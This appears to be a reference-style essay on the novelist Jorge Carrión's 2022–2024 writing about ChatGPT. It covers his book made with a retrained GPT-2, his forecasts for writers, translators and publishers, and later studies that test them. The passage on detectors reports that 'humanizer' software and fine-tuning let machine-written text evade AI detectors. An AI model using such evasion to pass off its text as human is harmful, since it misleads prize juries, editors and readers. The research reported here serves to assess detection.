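# Jorge Carrión's press essays on ChatGPT and generative AI, 2022 to 2024

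## Who Jorge Carrión is and what he wrote about AI

Jorge Carrión (born in Tarragona in 1976) is a Spanish novelist, cultural critic and newspaper columnist. He directs the master's degree in creative writing at UPF-BSM, the management school of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Around 2021 he began to write with language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so he had already used them when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2023 he published *Los campos electromagnéticos* (The Electromagnetic Fields), a book made with two earlier OpenAI models. The same year he wrote a press essay on what generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) would do to writing and publishing.

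Carrión wrote his doctoral thesis on the novelists Juan Goytisolo and W. G. Sebald. CCCB Lab's biographical note *Jorge Carrión* lists him as an editorial board member of the magazine *Lateral* from 2000 to 2005 and co-director of the literary journal *Quimera* from 2006 to 2009. In the University of Geneva's *Entrevista del 12 de diciembre de 2023 con Jorge Carrión*, he told students that he had gradually moved from studying single novels and films to studying whatever brings them to an audience, first bookshops and libraries, then Netflix, Amazon and YouTube. His books *Bookshops*, *Against Amazon* and *Lo viral* are part of that work. Algorithms first interested him because they choose what people read and watch, and only later because they might also write.

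Carrión first gave artificial intelligences a voice in fiction. His novel *Membrana* (2021) is a museum catalogue narrated by a collective of AIs who turn out to have exterminated humanity. *Solaris* (2020–2021) is a podcast of "sound essays" that won an Ondas, a Spanish broadcasting prize. An exhibition with an accompanying book, *Todos los museos son novelas de ciencia ficción*, followed in 2022. Carrión imitated a machine in all of these works, and *Los campos electromagnéticos* reversed the roles.

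### A language model trained on one writer

The idea for the book came from Taller Estampa, a Barcelona collective of artists and engineers. Grande Rosales (2025), in the review *Jorge Carrión y Taller Estampa*, dates the project to about 2021. Around then, Carrión came across a new Spanish translation of *Les Champs magnétiques*, which the French poets André Breton and Philippe Soupault wrote in the spring of 1919 and published the next year. It is the founding text of automatic writing, the surrealist practice of writing fast and without conscious control. Carrión drew his title and his argument from this coincidence. In *La escritura artificial*, an extract from the book's introduction, Carrión (2023) writes that just as literature absorbed the unconscious a century ago, it is now about to absorb text generated by machine learning.

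Knowing how a language model writes helps explain what he and Taller Estampa did. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers; GPT-2, the older of the two models in the book, has 1.5 billion of them. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token in a real text with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual token would have scored a little higher. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, as Saum-Pascual notes in *Lost in the Fields* (2026), a study of Carrión's book. Carrión writes that the training text for GPT-3 started as 45 terabytes of compressed web text and was filtered down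 to 570 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The model keeps most of its general command of the language, but its probabilities shift towards the vocabulary and sentence shapes of the new material. Carrión calls this step refinement. In an interview with Marcuzzi (2023) for the Argentine news agency Télam, he said that the texts used for refinement matter more than those used to train the base model, which is why the refined model wrote "a bit" like him. OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, so a small collective could download the model and train it further.

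Taller Estampa used three sets of data:

- a large number of texts published in Spanish, to give the model the language;
- a library of classics, general books on technology and contemporary culture, and books that had formed Carrión as a reader;
- his own articles, essays and novels.

He named the result "Jorge Carrión Espejo", *espejo* being Spanish for mirror.

Saum-Pascual observes that the book never makes clear whether Taller Estampa started from OpenAI's trained GPT-2 or kept only its architecture and trained it from scratch. Either way, the training on Carrión's own books came last, so "fine-tuned on his books" is a fair description. The model produced a sentence in which artificial intelligences have received the name "Visions", in English, and Carrión could not find the source of the word in his own work. Saum-Pascual thinks it is probably a remnant of OpenAI's original training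 data, which was mostly English. If so, Taller Estampa started from the trained model. This is plausible, but Spanish books about technology also contain many English words, and one word can't settle the question.

The book prints the settings that Taller Estampa used to generate the text, which is unusual for a literary work. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) is. If *s* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is exp(*s*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low *T* favours the most likely tokens, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. At 1.0, the setting used here, the model's probabilities stay as they are. A second setting restricted each choice to the 50 most likely tokens. The program also developed two candidate continuations at once and compared them before choosing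 one. A repetition penalty of 2.0 lowered the score of any token already used. This heavy penalty applies to articles and prepositions as much as to nouns, and it may well account for some of the strangeness of the prose.

The other machine-made part of the book involved no extra training. Carrión and Taller Estampa gave GPT-3 prompts adapted from the French poems' titles, so that "The Mirror without Silvering" became "The Pixel Mirror". GPT-3 sometimes answered in English, which Carrión attributed to "colonial logic", and they translated those answers with Google Translate. The remark fits his reading of the researcher Kate Crawford. In his introduction he quotes her point that every dataset contains a view of the world, and in TELOS's *Las lecturas sobre inteligencia artificial de Jorge Carrión* he calls her *Atlas of AI* perhaps the most important book published on the subject.

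Carrión told the Geneva students that he wrote the prompts, set the criteria and edited what the models wrote. The Buenos Aires press Caja Negra published the result in 2023. The book opens with a long introduction by Carrión, followed by the two generated texts and an epilogue on the method.

Even sympathetic readers have been cool toward the generated pages as literature. Carrión concedes that the GPT-2 text has no coherence "that we can decipher". Grande Rosales thinks the experiment matters more for its premises and procedure than for its output, and Saum-Pascual finds the GPT-3 section the least interesting part of the book. Yagmour Figuera (2023) is more favorable, placing the experiment in the tradition of "uncreative writing" and treating the models' errors and hallucinations as part of its value. Caja Negra claims only that the book was the first in Spanish to be co-written with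 AI, and Saum-Pascual has found nothing to contradict that. La Nación's *La escritura, del hipertexto a la IA* calls it the first such book in any language, but the American Ross Goodwin's *1 the Road* appeared in 2018.

### The newspapers

Carrión has written for the Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia* for most of his career; CCCB Lab says he has written for its culture supplement, *Cultura/s*, for more than fifteen years. It is less clear which American papers he has written for. CCCB Lab lists The New York Times, and The Creative Independent's *Jorge Carrion* specifies its Spanish edition, The New York Times en Español. By March 2023, his author notes named The Washington Post instead. Marcuzzi introduces him as a contributor to that paper and *La Vanguardia*, as does the note to the English version of his essay.

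There is no sign that he wrote about generative AI for the *New York Times*. His only *Times* column with a confirmed title and date is from 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, and is about something else. He may have written about ChatGPT for *La Vanguardia* or *The Washington Post*, since he certainly wrote about it somewhere. He told the Geneva students in December 2023 that a column on comics or contemporary art gets him very few readers, while one on television series or ChatGPT gets many, and that he tries to balance the two. He gave no titles, dates or newspapers.

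The texts that can be placed are these, in order of date:

- **10 February 2019, The New York Times.** "Las plataformas transforman nuestros modos de leer" (Platforms are changing the ways we read). According to the summary by NardaCr (2019), also headed *Las plataformas transforman nuestros modos de leer*, the column treats cultural platforms as curators run by human and artificial intelligence together, and calls on critics and academics to learn to read them.
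- **March–April 2023, *Nueva Sociedad*, a magazine.** "La escritura artificial: de los surrealistas a los algoritmos" (Artificial writing: from the surrealists to the algorithms). This is the extract from the introduction to *Los campos electromagnéticos*.
- **Written in March 2023, *Infobae*, an Argentine news site.** "El GPT-5, la escritura y la edición: escenarios del inminente futuro" (GPT-5, writing and publishing: scenarios of the imminent future), in two parts. It forecasts how language models will change the book trade.

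The list is short, although Carrión says the subject brings him readers. Only the last item is a press essay written after ChatGPT's release and about its consequences, so any account of what he argued in the newspapers has to rely heavily on it, with the 2023 interviews as support.

### The essay of March 2023

The essay can be dated from its first sentence, where Carrión writes that GPT-4 "was born last week". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A few lines later he mentions that Disney has just closed its metaverse division, which was news in the last days of March, so he probably finished or retouched the text then. According to Marcuzzi, whose interview is dated 19 March, Carrión had presented *Los campos electromagnéticos* in Buenos Aires that same week. He was therefore launching the book in the week OpenAI released GPT-4, a generation past GPT-3, the newer of the two models in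 the book.

Infobae published the Spanish text in two parts as *El GPT-5, la escritura y la edición*. The summary of the first part highlights the image of the author as architect and DJ, and the summary of the second stresses the need for an ethical framework of regulation. A feature in the Argentine newspaper La Voz, *Inteligencia artificial, ChatGPT y literatura*, reports his forecast that readers of human books and readers of machine books will become separate groups. Tenement Press published Peter Bush's complete English translation online as *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, with the GPT-5 phrase kept as a subheading.

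GPT-5 did not exist when Carrión put it in his title. He uses the name for whatever model would come next, and "GPT" on its own for language models in general, including those of other companies. His "ChatGPT3" is the ChatGPT of November 2022. This loose usage does little harm in a newspaper essay, except when he writes that GPT and other generative systems have "open coding", which he gives as the reason so many applications use them. That was true of GPT-2, the model Taller Estampa had retrained for him, but not of GPT-4, which outside developers could use only through OpenAI's own service.

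The essay has a short introduction followed by ten headed passages of a few paragraphs each. Each passage makes one or more forecasts, starting with writing and moving on to publishing and then the law. GPT-4's release was the occasion for the essay, but Carrión had already worked out part of its content. The forecast about separate readerships, with its comparison to chess and go, appears in the introduction to *Los campos electromagnéticos*, which he wrote before GPT-4 came out.

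Under the heading "Bonus tracks", Carrión then prints ten more forecasts, which GPT-4 generated after he had finished his own. Each is a sentence or two long and much blander than his. He later told the Geneva students that GPT-4 had come up with seven of the ideas he had reached alone, though it hadn't developed them as he had. He concluded that literature recombines words and ideas already in circulation, so a model trained on enough text will arrive at many of the same ones.

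Seven is a generous count. Four of GPT-4's items plainly match something in his essay: help with plots and characters, personalised books, automatic synopses, and disputes over authorship and intellectual property. Reaching seven requires looser pairings, such as GPT-4's "discovery of young and emerging talent" with Carrión's automated readers' reports on manuscripts. GPT-4's list has nothing on translation, audiobooks or new novels by dead authors. Carrión did not print his prompt, so readers cannot tell how far its wording steered the model towards the ideas that match his.

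## What becomes of the writer

In his March 2023 essay, Carrión expects writers to keep their place but change their job. They would spend less time composing sentences and more time planning text, then choosing and correcting what a model produces. Most of his claims can now be checked against evidence from 2025 and 2026.

### From writing to editing

Carrión's safest forecast was that language models would be built into word processors. Writers already used Google searches, automatic correction, cut and paste and auto-completion, and he saw no reason why they would stop there. In March 2023 they still had to open a separate application, but he expected the models to be in Word's menu within months. A writer could then ask for a paragraph, a plot or a character and adapt it. He thought some authors would use the models as much as they could, while others would disconnect from the internet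 or write by hand.

He was right, but the prediction was an easy one, since Microsoft announced its Copilot assistant for Word that same month and the essay mentions that the integration was under way. He imagined a menu that people open when they want help, and didn't foresee how little they would have to ask. Saum-Pascual, writing in Word with Copilot switched on, describes software that shapes a thought as soon as it reaches the page, and sometimes before.

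Carrión's larger forecast is that people who let a model generate most of their text will stop being only writers and become designers and editors. A model needs careful instruction to produce anything good, and somebody then has to correct, check and rework the result. He adds that literature was always a remix, so the change is one of degree. He compares the new writer to an architect who is also a DJ. The architect draws the plans and calculates the structure, and the DJ makes new music from melodies that partly belong to other people. The comparison describes well how he made his own book, and La Voz lists mixing among his tasks.

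"Editor" may understate the work involved. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a story-writing assistant developed with writers, lists writers' complaints about model prose: repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralistic endings. An editor can cut a cliché, but adding subtext to a scene that has none means rewriting the scene. The paper also notes that newer models are better at creative writing, so their prose should need less repair.

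Opinion pages, where Carrión works, give a rough idea of how many writers have changed jobs. In August 2026 the news site Semafor looked at a month of guest columns in The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times, 310 in all. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram labelled 10 of them as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. Pangram found no sign of AI in about five columns in six. The larger number of partly AI-written columns is roughly what one would expect if writers use AI to different degrees.

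### New books by dead authors

Film studios rejuvenate famous actors and bring dead ones back, so Carrión imagines neural networks that write like the great authors of the past. Agatha Christie and Ian Fleming could publish new stories about Poirot and James Bond, "several a year, even." He points out that heirs already let other writers continue an author's work. Carlos Zanón wrote a new novel about the detective Pepe Carvalho with the permission of Manuel Vázquez Montalbán's heirs, and David Lagercrantz continued Stieg Larsson's saga.

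Christie did come back in 2025, but as a teacher. BBC Maestro, a company that sells online courses, released a writing course presented by a digital version of her, made with her estate's cooperation. An actress performed the part, AI supplied Christie's face and voice, and scholars assembled the script from her writings and interviews. The words, which were the subject of Carrión's forecast, were therefore still Christie's own.

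The closest test of that is an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same brief: twenty excerpts from the author, a description of the style, and a detailed account of the passage's content. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors and had it write again. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public saw a human passage and a machine passage side by side, without being told which was which, and chose one. The writers never judged their own work.

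The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage.

| Question and type of model | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than shares. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must pick one of two, this equals the square of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's share of the choices. A ratio of 8.16 for style among the trained writers therefore means a share of 74%. The table's figures for prompted models were converted with the same formula.

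All 30 authors in the fine-tuning round were alive, because the researchers wanted to know about living writers' incomes. The models also imitated Hemingway, Woolf and García Márquez, but only from a prompt, and the trained writers usually preferred human imitations to prompted ones. Still, nothing suggests that a dead author would be harder to fine-tune on. The results did not depend on how much an author had written. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, before any editing, compared with the $25,000 that one of the human writers would have earned for a manuscript of that length.

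An estate could probably get convincing Christie sentences for very little money, but it is less clear whether it could get a Christie novel. The brief specified what had to happen in each passage, and people read Christie more for the puzzle than for the prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models they tested could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words, though they expected this to change.

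### Do books divide the way chess did?

Carrión twice predicted that literature would split into two circuits. In the introduction to *Los campos electromagnéticos*, he mentions chess, go and poker, which some people play against each other and others play against machines, and concludes that the book market will split in the same way. In the later press essay, he drops poker and divides readers into those who read texts by humans and those who get used to reading texts by GPT.

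Human chess has done well since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, because everyone knows who is playing and spectators want to see a contest between two people, even though a phone plays better than either of them. Organisers treat help from a computer as cheating and look for it. Nobody has to argue about whether the machine is stronger, because a chess game has a winner. A model can't defeat novelists in that sense, since books have no winner, but it can take their readers. Computer chess never took the public away from the world championship, whereas a machine-written thriller competes with human ones for the same evenings.

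Literature lacks the first of chess's protections. A team at Villanova University in the United States took three stories by human authors, had AI produce a version of each, and tested the six texts on 1,682 readers, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 新京报. The readers could not tell which stories were AI-generated, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). They also rated the AI texts as better and more absorbing, especially when those texts were wrongly credited to a person (Darth Sahara, *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, 2026). The study used only six stories, and the AI versions started from plots that were already worked out. But Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reported in December on a study that also found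 people not very good at telling human and AI fiction apart.

A New York Times quiz from March 2026 is a much larger but weaker piece of evidence. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude, the model competing in the quiz, had also picked the human passages, and that some of these were not especially good.

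The second protection does exist, at least in part. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that people in the university's tests found creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed AI had helped with it, even if the text was identical. Many readers would apparently choose the human circuit if they could find it, but they depend on labels and honest authors to do so.

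Poker, the game Carrión dropped, may be the better comparison. Online, a player can lose money to a program while believing that the opponent is a person. Carrión seems to expect something like this in literature. He thinks the most interesting work will appear in "hybrid, frontier areas": books of uncertain origin, prizes won with undeclared help, and suspicious pseudonyms. "Will the next Elena Ferrante be an algorithm?" he asks, of the Italian novelist who has never revealed her identity. It's a good question, but it undermines the forecast it accompanies, because readers who want to stay in one circuit cannot do so if writers conceal how they made the best books.

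New writers have the most to lose. In a 2025 ruling that Chakrabarty and colleagues discuss, the US judge Vince Chhabria supposed that established authors would keep their readers, while a mass of AI books might prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think well-known authors are exposed too, because fine-tuned models imitate the very voice that distinguishes them.

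### The unexpected link

What would remain for people to do? Carrión gave his fullest answer in the Télam interview with Marcuzzi. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Academic essays, bestsellers, Instagram poetry and self-help books repeat formulas with minimal variations, and they do not experiment.
2. Language models are very good at repeating and remixing formulas.
3. Models will therefore match human writers in these genres first.
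4. A model cannot build an argument that joins two subjects whose relation is not evident.
5. The future of human writing therefore lies in trying out such connections.

His example was a column he had just written about FC Barcelona, which was then in crisis over suspicions that it had bought referees. He said an algorithm could have written the first part. The column then turns to a different crisis in football, which is that a match lasts 90 minutes and people can no longer concentrate on anything for more than a few seconds.

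The academic essay is an odd item on Carrión's list. He seems to have put it there because of his own doctoral thesis, which became his least read book and the one that stimulated him least. Its layout is formulaic, but the value of an academic essay depends on whether its findings are new and true, and a model can reproduce the layout without doing the research.

The third step is doubtful for another reason. The writers on whose work Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned their models include the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, whose books are not formulaic. The experiment didn't compare genres, so it doesn't show which would fall to AI first, but it does show that literary style offers little protection. Carrión expected this. When Marcuzzi asked whether an algorithm might one day tell literary language from other language, he answered "without doubt" and predicted that GPT-4,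 5, 6 or 7 would be fine-tuned for style, with literary ambition. He was right about the technique, and it worked on models that are now old.

The argument depends on the fourth step, which the experiment didn't test because the researchers gave both the humans and the models their content. But Carrión offers a counterexample in the same interview. He says that while working on the book, he was moved when the machine produced a very good phrase or metaphor that he hadn't expected. A metaphor links distant things, though he could reply that it isn't yet an argument, and that a person had to notice it and do something with it. That reply would fit the epilogue to his book, where, as Yagmour Figuera quotes him, he says that GPT lacks the ability to develop ideas. This claim is more defensible, but it describes the models he had used by early 2023 and is no reason to expect the same limit in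 later ones.

The football column supports the same conclusion. The link between long matches and short attention spans was not new in 2023. Florentino Pérez, the president of Real Madrid, had suggested in 2021 that matches might have to become shorter because young people found them too long, and newspapers everywhere repeated it. The idea would have appeared many times in the training data of a model trained on the web. Carrión's contribution was to bring it into a column about referees, at the point where readers expected more about referees. Choosing what to put next to what is quite close to the DJ's work.

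Carrión also gave an answer that is harder to test. He told Marcuzzi that algorithms cannot have fun and lack humour and irony; writing the book with Taller Estampa had been partly a party and a ritual. Some of the writers in the experiment reached a similar position after a less cheerful experience. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of them after telling them that they had preferred machine passages to human ones. Many no longer trusted their own judgement of good prose and began to locate the value of writing in the process and the intention behind it. No blind test can refute that view, but it may not help them earn a living, since a reader who buys a book mostly gets the text rather than the process behind it.

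### Ten forecasts against ten

The ten forecasts that GPT-4 generated for the end of Carrión's essay are a small test of the argument about links. Nine describe benefits, among them faster output, cleaner grammar and interactive stories. The third and fourth, on correcting style and on editing, are almost the same. Only the tenth raises a difficulty, who counts as the author and who owns the rights, and GPT-4 presents even that favorably, as a source of "interesting debates".

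Both lists cover personalised books and mass production. On personalised books, GPT-4's list includes alternative endings, extra scenes and adjustable levels of difficulty. Carrión starts with much the same ideas, then recalls that platforms already choose advertisements to suit each user and imagines brands paying for their products to appear in the stories: "From sexist or racist bias to advertising bias." He makes the same kind of turn in the football column, and GPT-4's list has nothing like it. On mass production, GPT-4's list mentions the author who can publish more, while Carrión also considers the magazine that has to read it all.

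The model predicts forms of literary expression that nobody has seen before, whereas Carrión mostly expects a more intense remixing of what already exists.

The comparison favours Carrión, but it rests on one answer from one model to a prompt he did not print. Asking how GPT-4 will change publishing is likely to produce a promotional answer, and companies train their assistants to be agreeable. A request for risks, or for parallels with other industries, might well have produced the point about advertising.

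### Who trains whom

Saum-Pascual doubts that the architect and DJ is in charge, arguing that a person who hands writing over to a predictive model becomes the curator of a corporate product, "an editor rather than a point of origin". The argument draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that people have always moved memory and thought into external tools, including writing, and that these tools shape what people can then think. A commercial language model belongs to a company, and writers may adapt to its patterns without noticing, even if they set out to train it.

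Saum-Pascual tested this by writing part of the study with ChatGPT. The chatbot brought up the Argentine writer Pablo Katchadjian, whom the prompt had not mentioned, and got Stiegler "quite wrong" by simplifying him. Saum-Pascual ended the collaboration, unsure whether the model had learned to sound human or the human had begun to sound like the model. One scholar's experience is weak evidence about writers in general, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite several studies in which creative work made with AI became less diverse as a whole, as one would expect if Saum-Pascual's argument is right.

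Carrión's texts contain a partial reply. He had seen the problem, since he ends his introduction by asking who is playing with whom. He also had more control over his retrained GPT-2 than almost any writer has over a model. That control defends his book better than his forecast, because a writer who uses the assistant in Word's menu chooses neither the training texts nor the settings. He told the Chilean newspaper La Tercera that the enemy is not AIs or robots but the men and women who make decisions. This concedes the point about corporations but doesn't address the worry about prose, because a model could make writers sound alike whoever owned it.

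Yagmour Figuera is less sorry to lose the idea of the author as a point of origin. The American poet Kenneth Goldsmith uses the term "uncreative writing" for work in which the author selects, filters and rearranges existing text, and Yagmour Figuera reads *Los campos electromagnéticos* in that tradition. Carrión's DJ also fits it. Yagmour Figuera argues that human writers recombine what they have read too, so recombination is a poor reason to deny that a machine is creative. Since Carrión agrees that literature was always a remix, he has to distinguish people from machines by how far apart the combined things are, or by who decides to combine them, rather than by recombination itself.

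Yagmour Figuera sees the machine's own contribution largely in its mistakes. When GPT-3 was asked several times to name the first book written by an AI, one of its answers was *The Little Prince*. When asked how it began to write, it replied that it had started at school, in language class, like everyone else. These are among the most enjoyable moments in the book, but they come from a particular generation of models. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the AI detector Pangram recognised 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had removed most of the oddities that gave the text away, so writers who want to use the machine's errors will have fewer to choose from.

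Goldsmith's kind of author also knows where the borrowed text comes from, as a DJ knows which records are playing. Carrión did not know where the text came from when he puzzled over the stray word "Visions".

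## Publishers, translators, prizes and schools

Carrión expected that writers' shift from composing text to checking it would spread through the book trade. His March 2023 essay goes through the trade almost job by job, beginning with translators.

### Translators of plain texts

Carrión thought machine translation had advanced even more strikingly than machine writing. He saw no sense in a person typing out a translation of a straightforward text, one without metaphors, double meanings or layers. His examples include manuals, academic papers, commercial bestsellers and self-help books. Translators of these texts would instead check the machine's version for misread expressions, incoherence and false data, then revise the style. He expected demanding prose and poetry to stay with human translators, "at least, for the moment," because people are better at judging a text as a whole.

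Publishers have since set about the same limit on AI translation as Carrión did. In November 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced that it would use AI to translate fewer than ten books into English, all of them commercial fiction. Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher, said in March 2025 that it would use AI to translate foreign-language books into English and have copy-editors check the result. Both publishers chose books that were unlikely to be translated into English otherwise, so neither project is evidence of AI taking commissions from translators.

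In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of the translators who answered said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Only about 800 members, across all professions, replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the survey covers income, which Carrión's forecast leaves out. He reassures everyone who oversees the whole publishing process that their work is safe. In his forecast, a translator who becomes a reviser keeps a job, but publishers generally pay less per page for revision than for translation.

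### Inside the publishing house

Carrión thought generative AI was changing so fast that publishers should employ somebody to follow it, decide what to adopt and train the staff. He saw the first effects in marketing and expected the biggest ones in editorial work. He expected models to write first drafts of blurbs and author notes, as well as readers' reports, the short assessments that help editors choose which manuscripts to consider. He said he wouldn't be surprised if large publishing groups opened a department of algorithmic translation.

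Carrión told Marcuzzi that one new profession had already appeared: the expert in writing with algorithms, who can both program and write, and adapts a model to a company's needs. It didn't last long as a separate job, and by April 2025 The Wall Street Journal was calling the prompt engineer obsolete, because newer models needed less careful prompting and companies were training their ordinary staff instead. Readers' reports are harder to check, since publishers rarely disclose how they sort manuscripts.

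Carrión attributes the spread of these uses to open code, but GPT-4's code was not open. Two of his examples, Be My Eyes (an app that helps blind people identify what is in front of them) and Duolingo (language lessons), reached GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers. That access is enough to build an app, so his forecast still holds despite the mistake. It does change the specialist's job, though, because a publisher that relies on such access sends unpublished manuscripts to an outside company, which can raise its prices or withdraw the model. Publishers who want a model they can keep and retrain, as Taller Estampa did with GPT-2, need one whose parameters are public.

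### Stories for one reader, voices for hire

Personalised books existed long before ChatGPT, mostly as children's stories with the child's name printed in. Carrión pointed out that a language model can vary the whole text. He expected many people to pay for professional help with such books, and he wanted the professionals to have "names, surnames, cv, labour rights". In August 2025 Google added a feature called Storybook to its Gemini chatbot. It writes, illustrates and reads aloud a personalised ten-page story on request, with no editor involved.

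Carrión also expected brands to pay for a place in these stories. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, but they would appear below the answers and be labelled as advertising. Readers would find paid mentions inside the story much harder to notice.

Carrión's predictions about audiobooks were safer. He expected investment to go to them because they were growing faster than e-books, and synthetic voices were starting to sound less robotic. Apple had begun selling audiobooks with synthetic narrators two months before he wrote, and in May 2025 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, offered publishers more than 100 AI voices. Carrión also noted that anyone could now clone a voice, and imagined books apparently read by Emma Thompson or by Constantino Romero, a Spanish dubbing actor who died in 2013. He wrote that a market in the rights to voices was "only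 a matter of time". Little more than a year later, in July 2024, the voice company ElevenLabs announced agreements with the estates of Judy Garland, James Dean and Laurence Olivier to have their voices read texts in its app.

### Detectors and open prizes

Easily generated text also raises the question of who wrote it, which Carrión approached through two examples. Universities had long used Turnitin, a program that checks students' work for plagiarism by comparing it with existing texts, and its makers were extending it to recognise AI writing. The American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had received a flood of stories written with ChatGPT, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on 20 February 2023 after counting about 500 of them that month. Carrión thought it very likely that people were also entering thousands of such texts for literary prizes. He wanted competitions,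 academic journals and "all branches of publishing" to use AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text.

*Clarkesworld* is weak support for this, because Clarke's problem was the volume of stories, which he found easy to recognise. A prize jury needs a detector for a single good manuscript that arouses no suspicion.

Carrión asks people to treat work written by or with a model as normal. Japan's Hoshi prize for science fiction accepts non-human authors, and a story that a research team produced with a program passed its first round in 2016. The Itaú prize for digital stories, run by a foundation in Argentina, was creating a category for AI, which Carrión says would be the first in Spanish.

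The two demands are compatible if the offence is concealing the use of AI. Each prize would announce whether it admits AI, authors would declare how they used it, and a detector would check their declarations. Writers who work with a model could then enter the prizes that accept such work, and juries that want human work could require it. This arrangement suits prizes that ban AI, and prizes that welcome it need no detector. It works much less well for prizes that allow AI to correct a text but not to draft it, because someone must then establish how much the model did.

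### What detectors get wrong

Early detectors measured how predictable each word was, on the theory that models choose more predictable words than people do. Classic and formal prose is also predictable, so the detectors repeatedly flagged it as machine-written. Herrerías (2026), in *La literatura y la inteligencia artificial*, explains that the American detector Pangram is instead a neural network trained partly on "synthetic mirrors", machine-written counterparts of human texts, from which it learns differences in style. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one before labelling the whole.

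Pangram very seldom labels human writing as AI-generated. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested it on 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT, and it mislabelled one. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and neither made a false accusation. At a rate of one error in 5,000, a prize that received 2,200 human-written manuscripts a year would wrongly accuse one author every two or three years. Given the margin of error in Nakajima and Mizuno's figure, the number could be as high as two or three a year, which a jury could still look into individually.

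Detectors are much worse at catching all AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite abstracts. They then trained their own detectors on each company's older versions and tested them on the next. The detectors still caught the rewrites by most new versions, but at one change of generation, to Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the share caught fell from above 99% to 3.8%. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, solved that problem, but together they flagged one human abstract in eight. A prize with 2,200 honest entrants would have to investigate about 260 of them.

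Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied uses of AI that fall between correcting a text and drafting one. They took 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and had Google's Gemini produce three versions of each. They then ran the texts through a "humanizer", software that disguises machine prose. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

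| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini rewrote the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini rewrote it with the whole article at hand | 80% | 45% |
| Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All Gemini versions, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues treat the simple rewrite as a stand-in for permitted help. This is generous, because they asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. Even so, a jury can't tell from a Pangram flag whether the author drafted the text. The last row is a bigger problem for Carrión's proposal, because an author who openly polishes a manuscript with a chatbot is more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the whole text and then disguises it. Fine-tuning can also hide machine writing, and Chakrabarty and colleagues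 found that GPTZero misclassified fine-tuned prose as human even more often than Pangram did.

Editors have adopted detectors anyway. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the detector Pangram on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

### The Almadía prize

Carrión predicted that authors who secretly used neural networks would win prizes. In October 2026 the Spanish newspaper El País reported what looked like such a case. *Com reconeixerem un escriptor després d'Almadía* (Eandi Cuttica, 2026) gives the fullest account.

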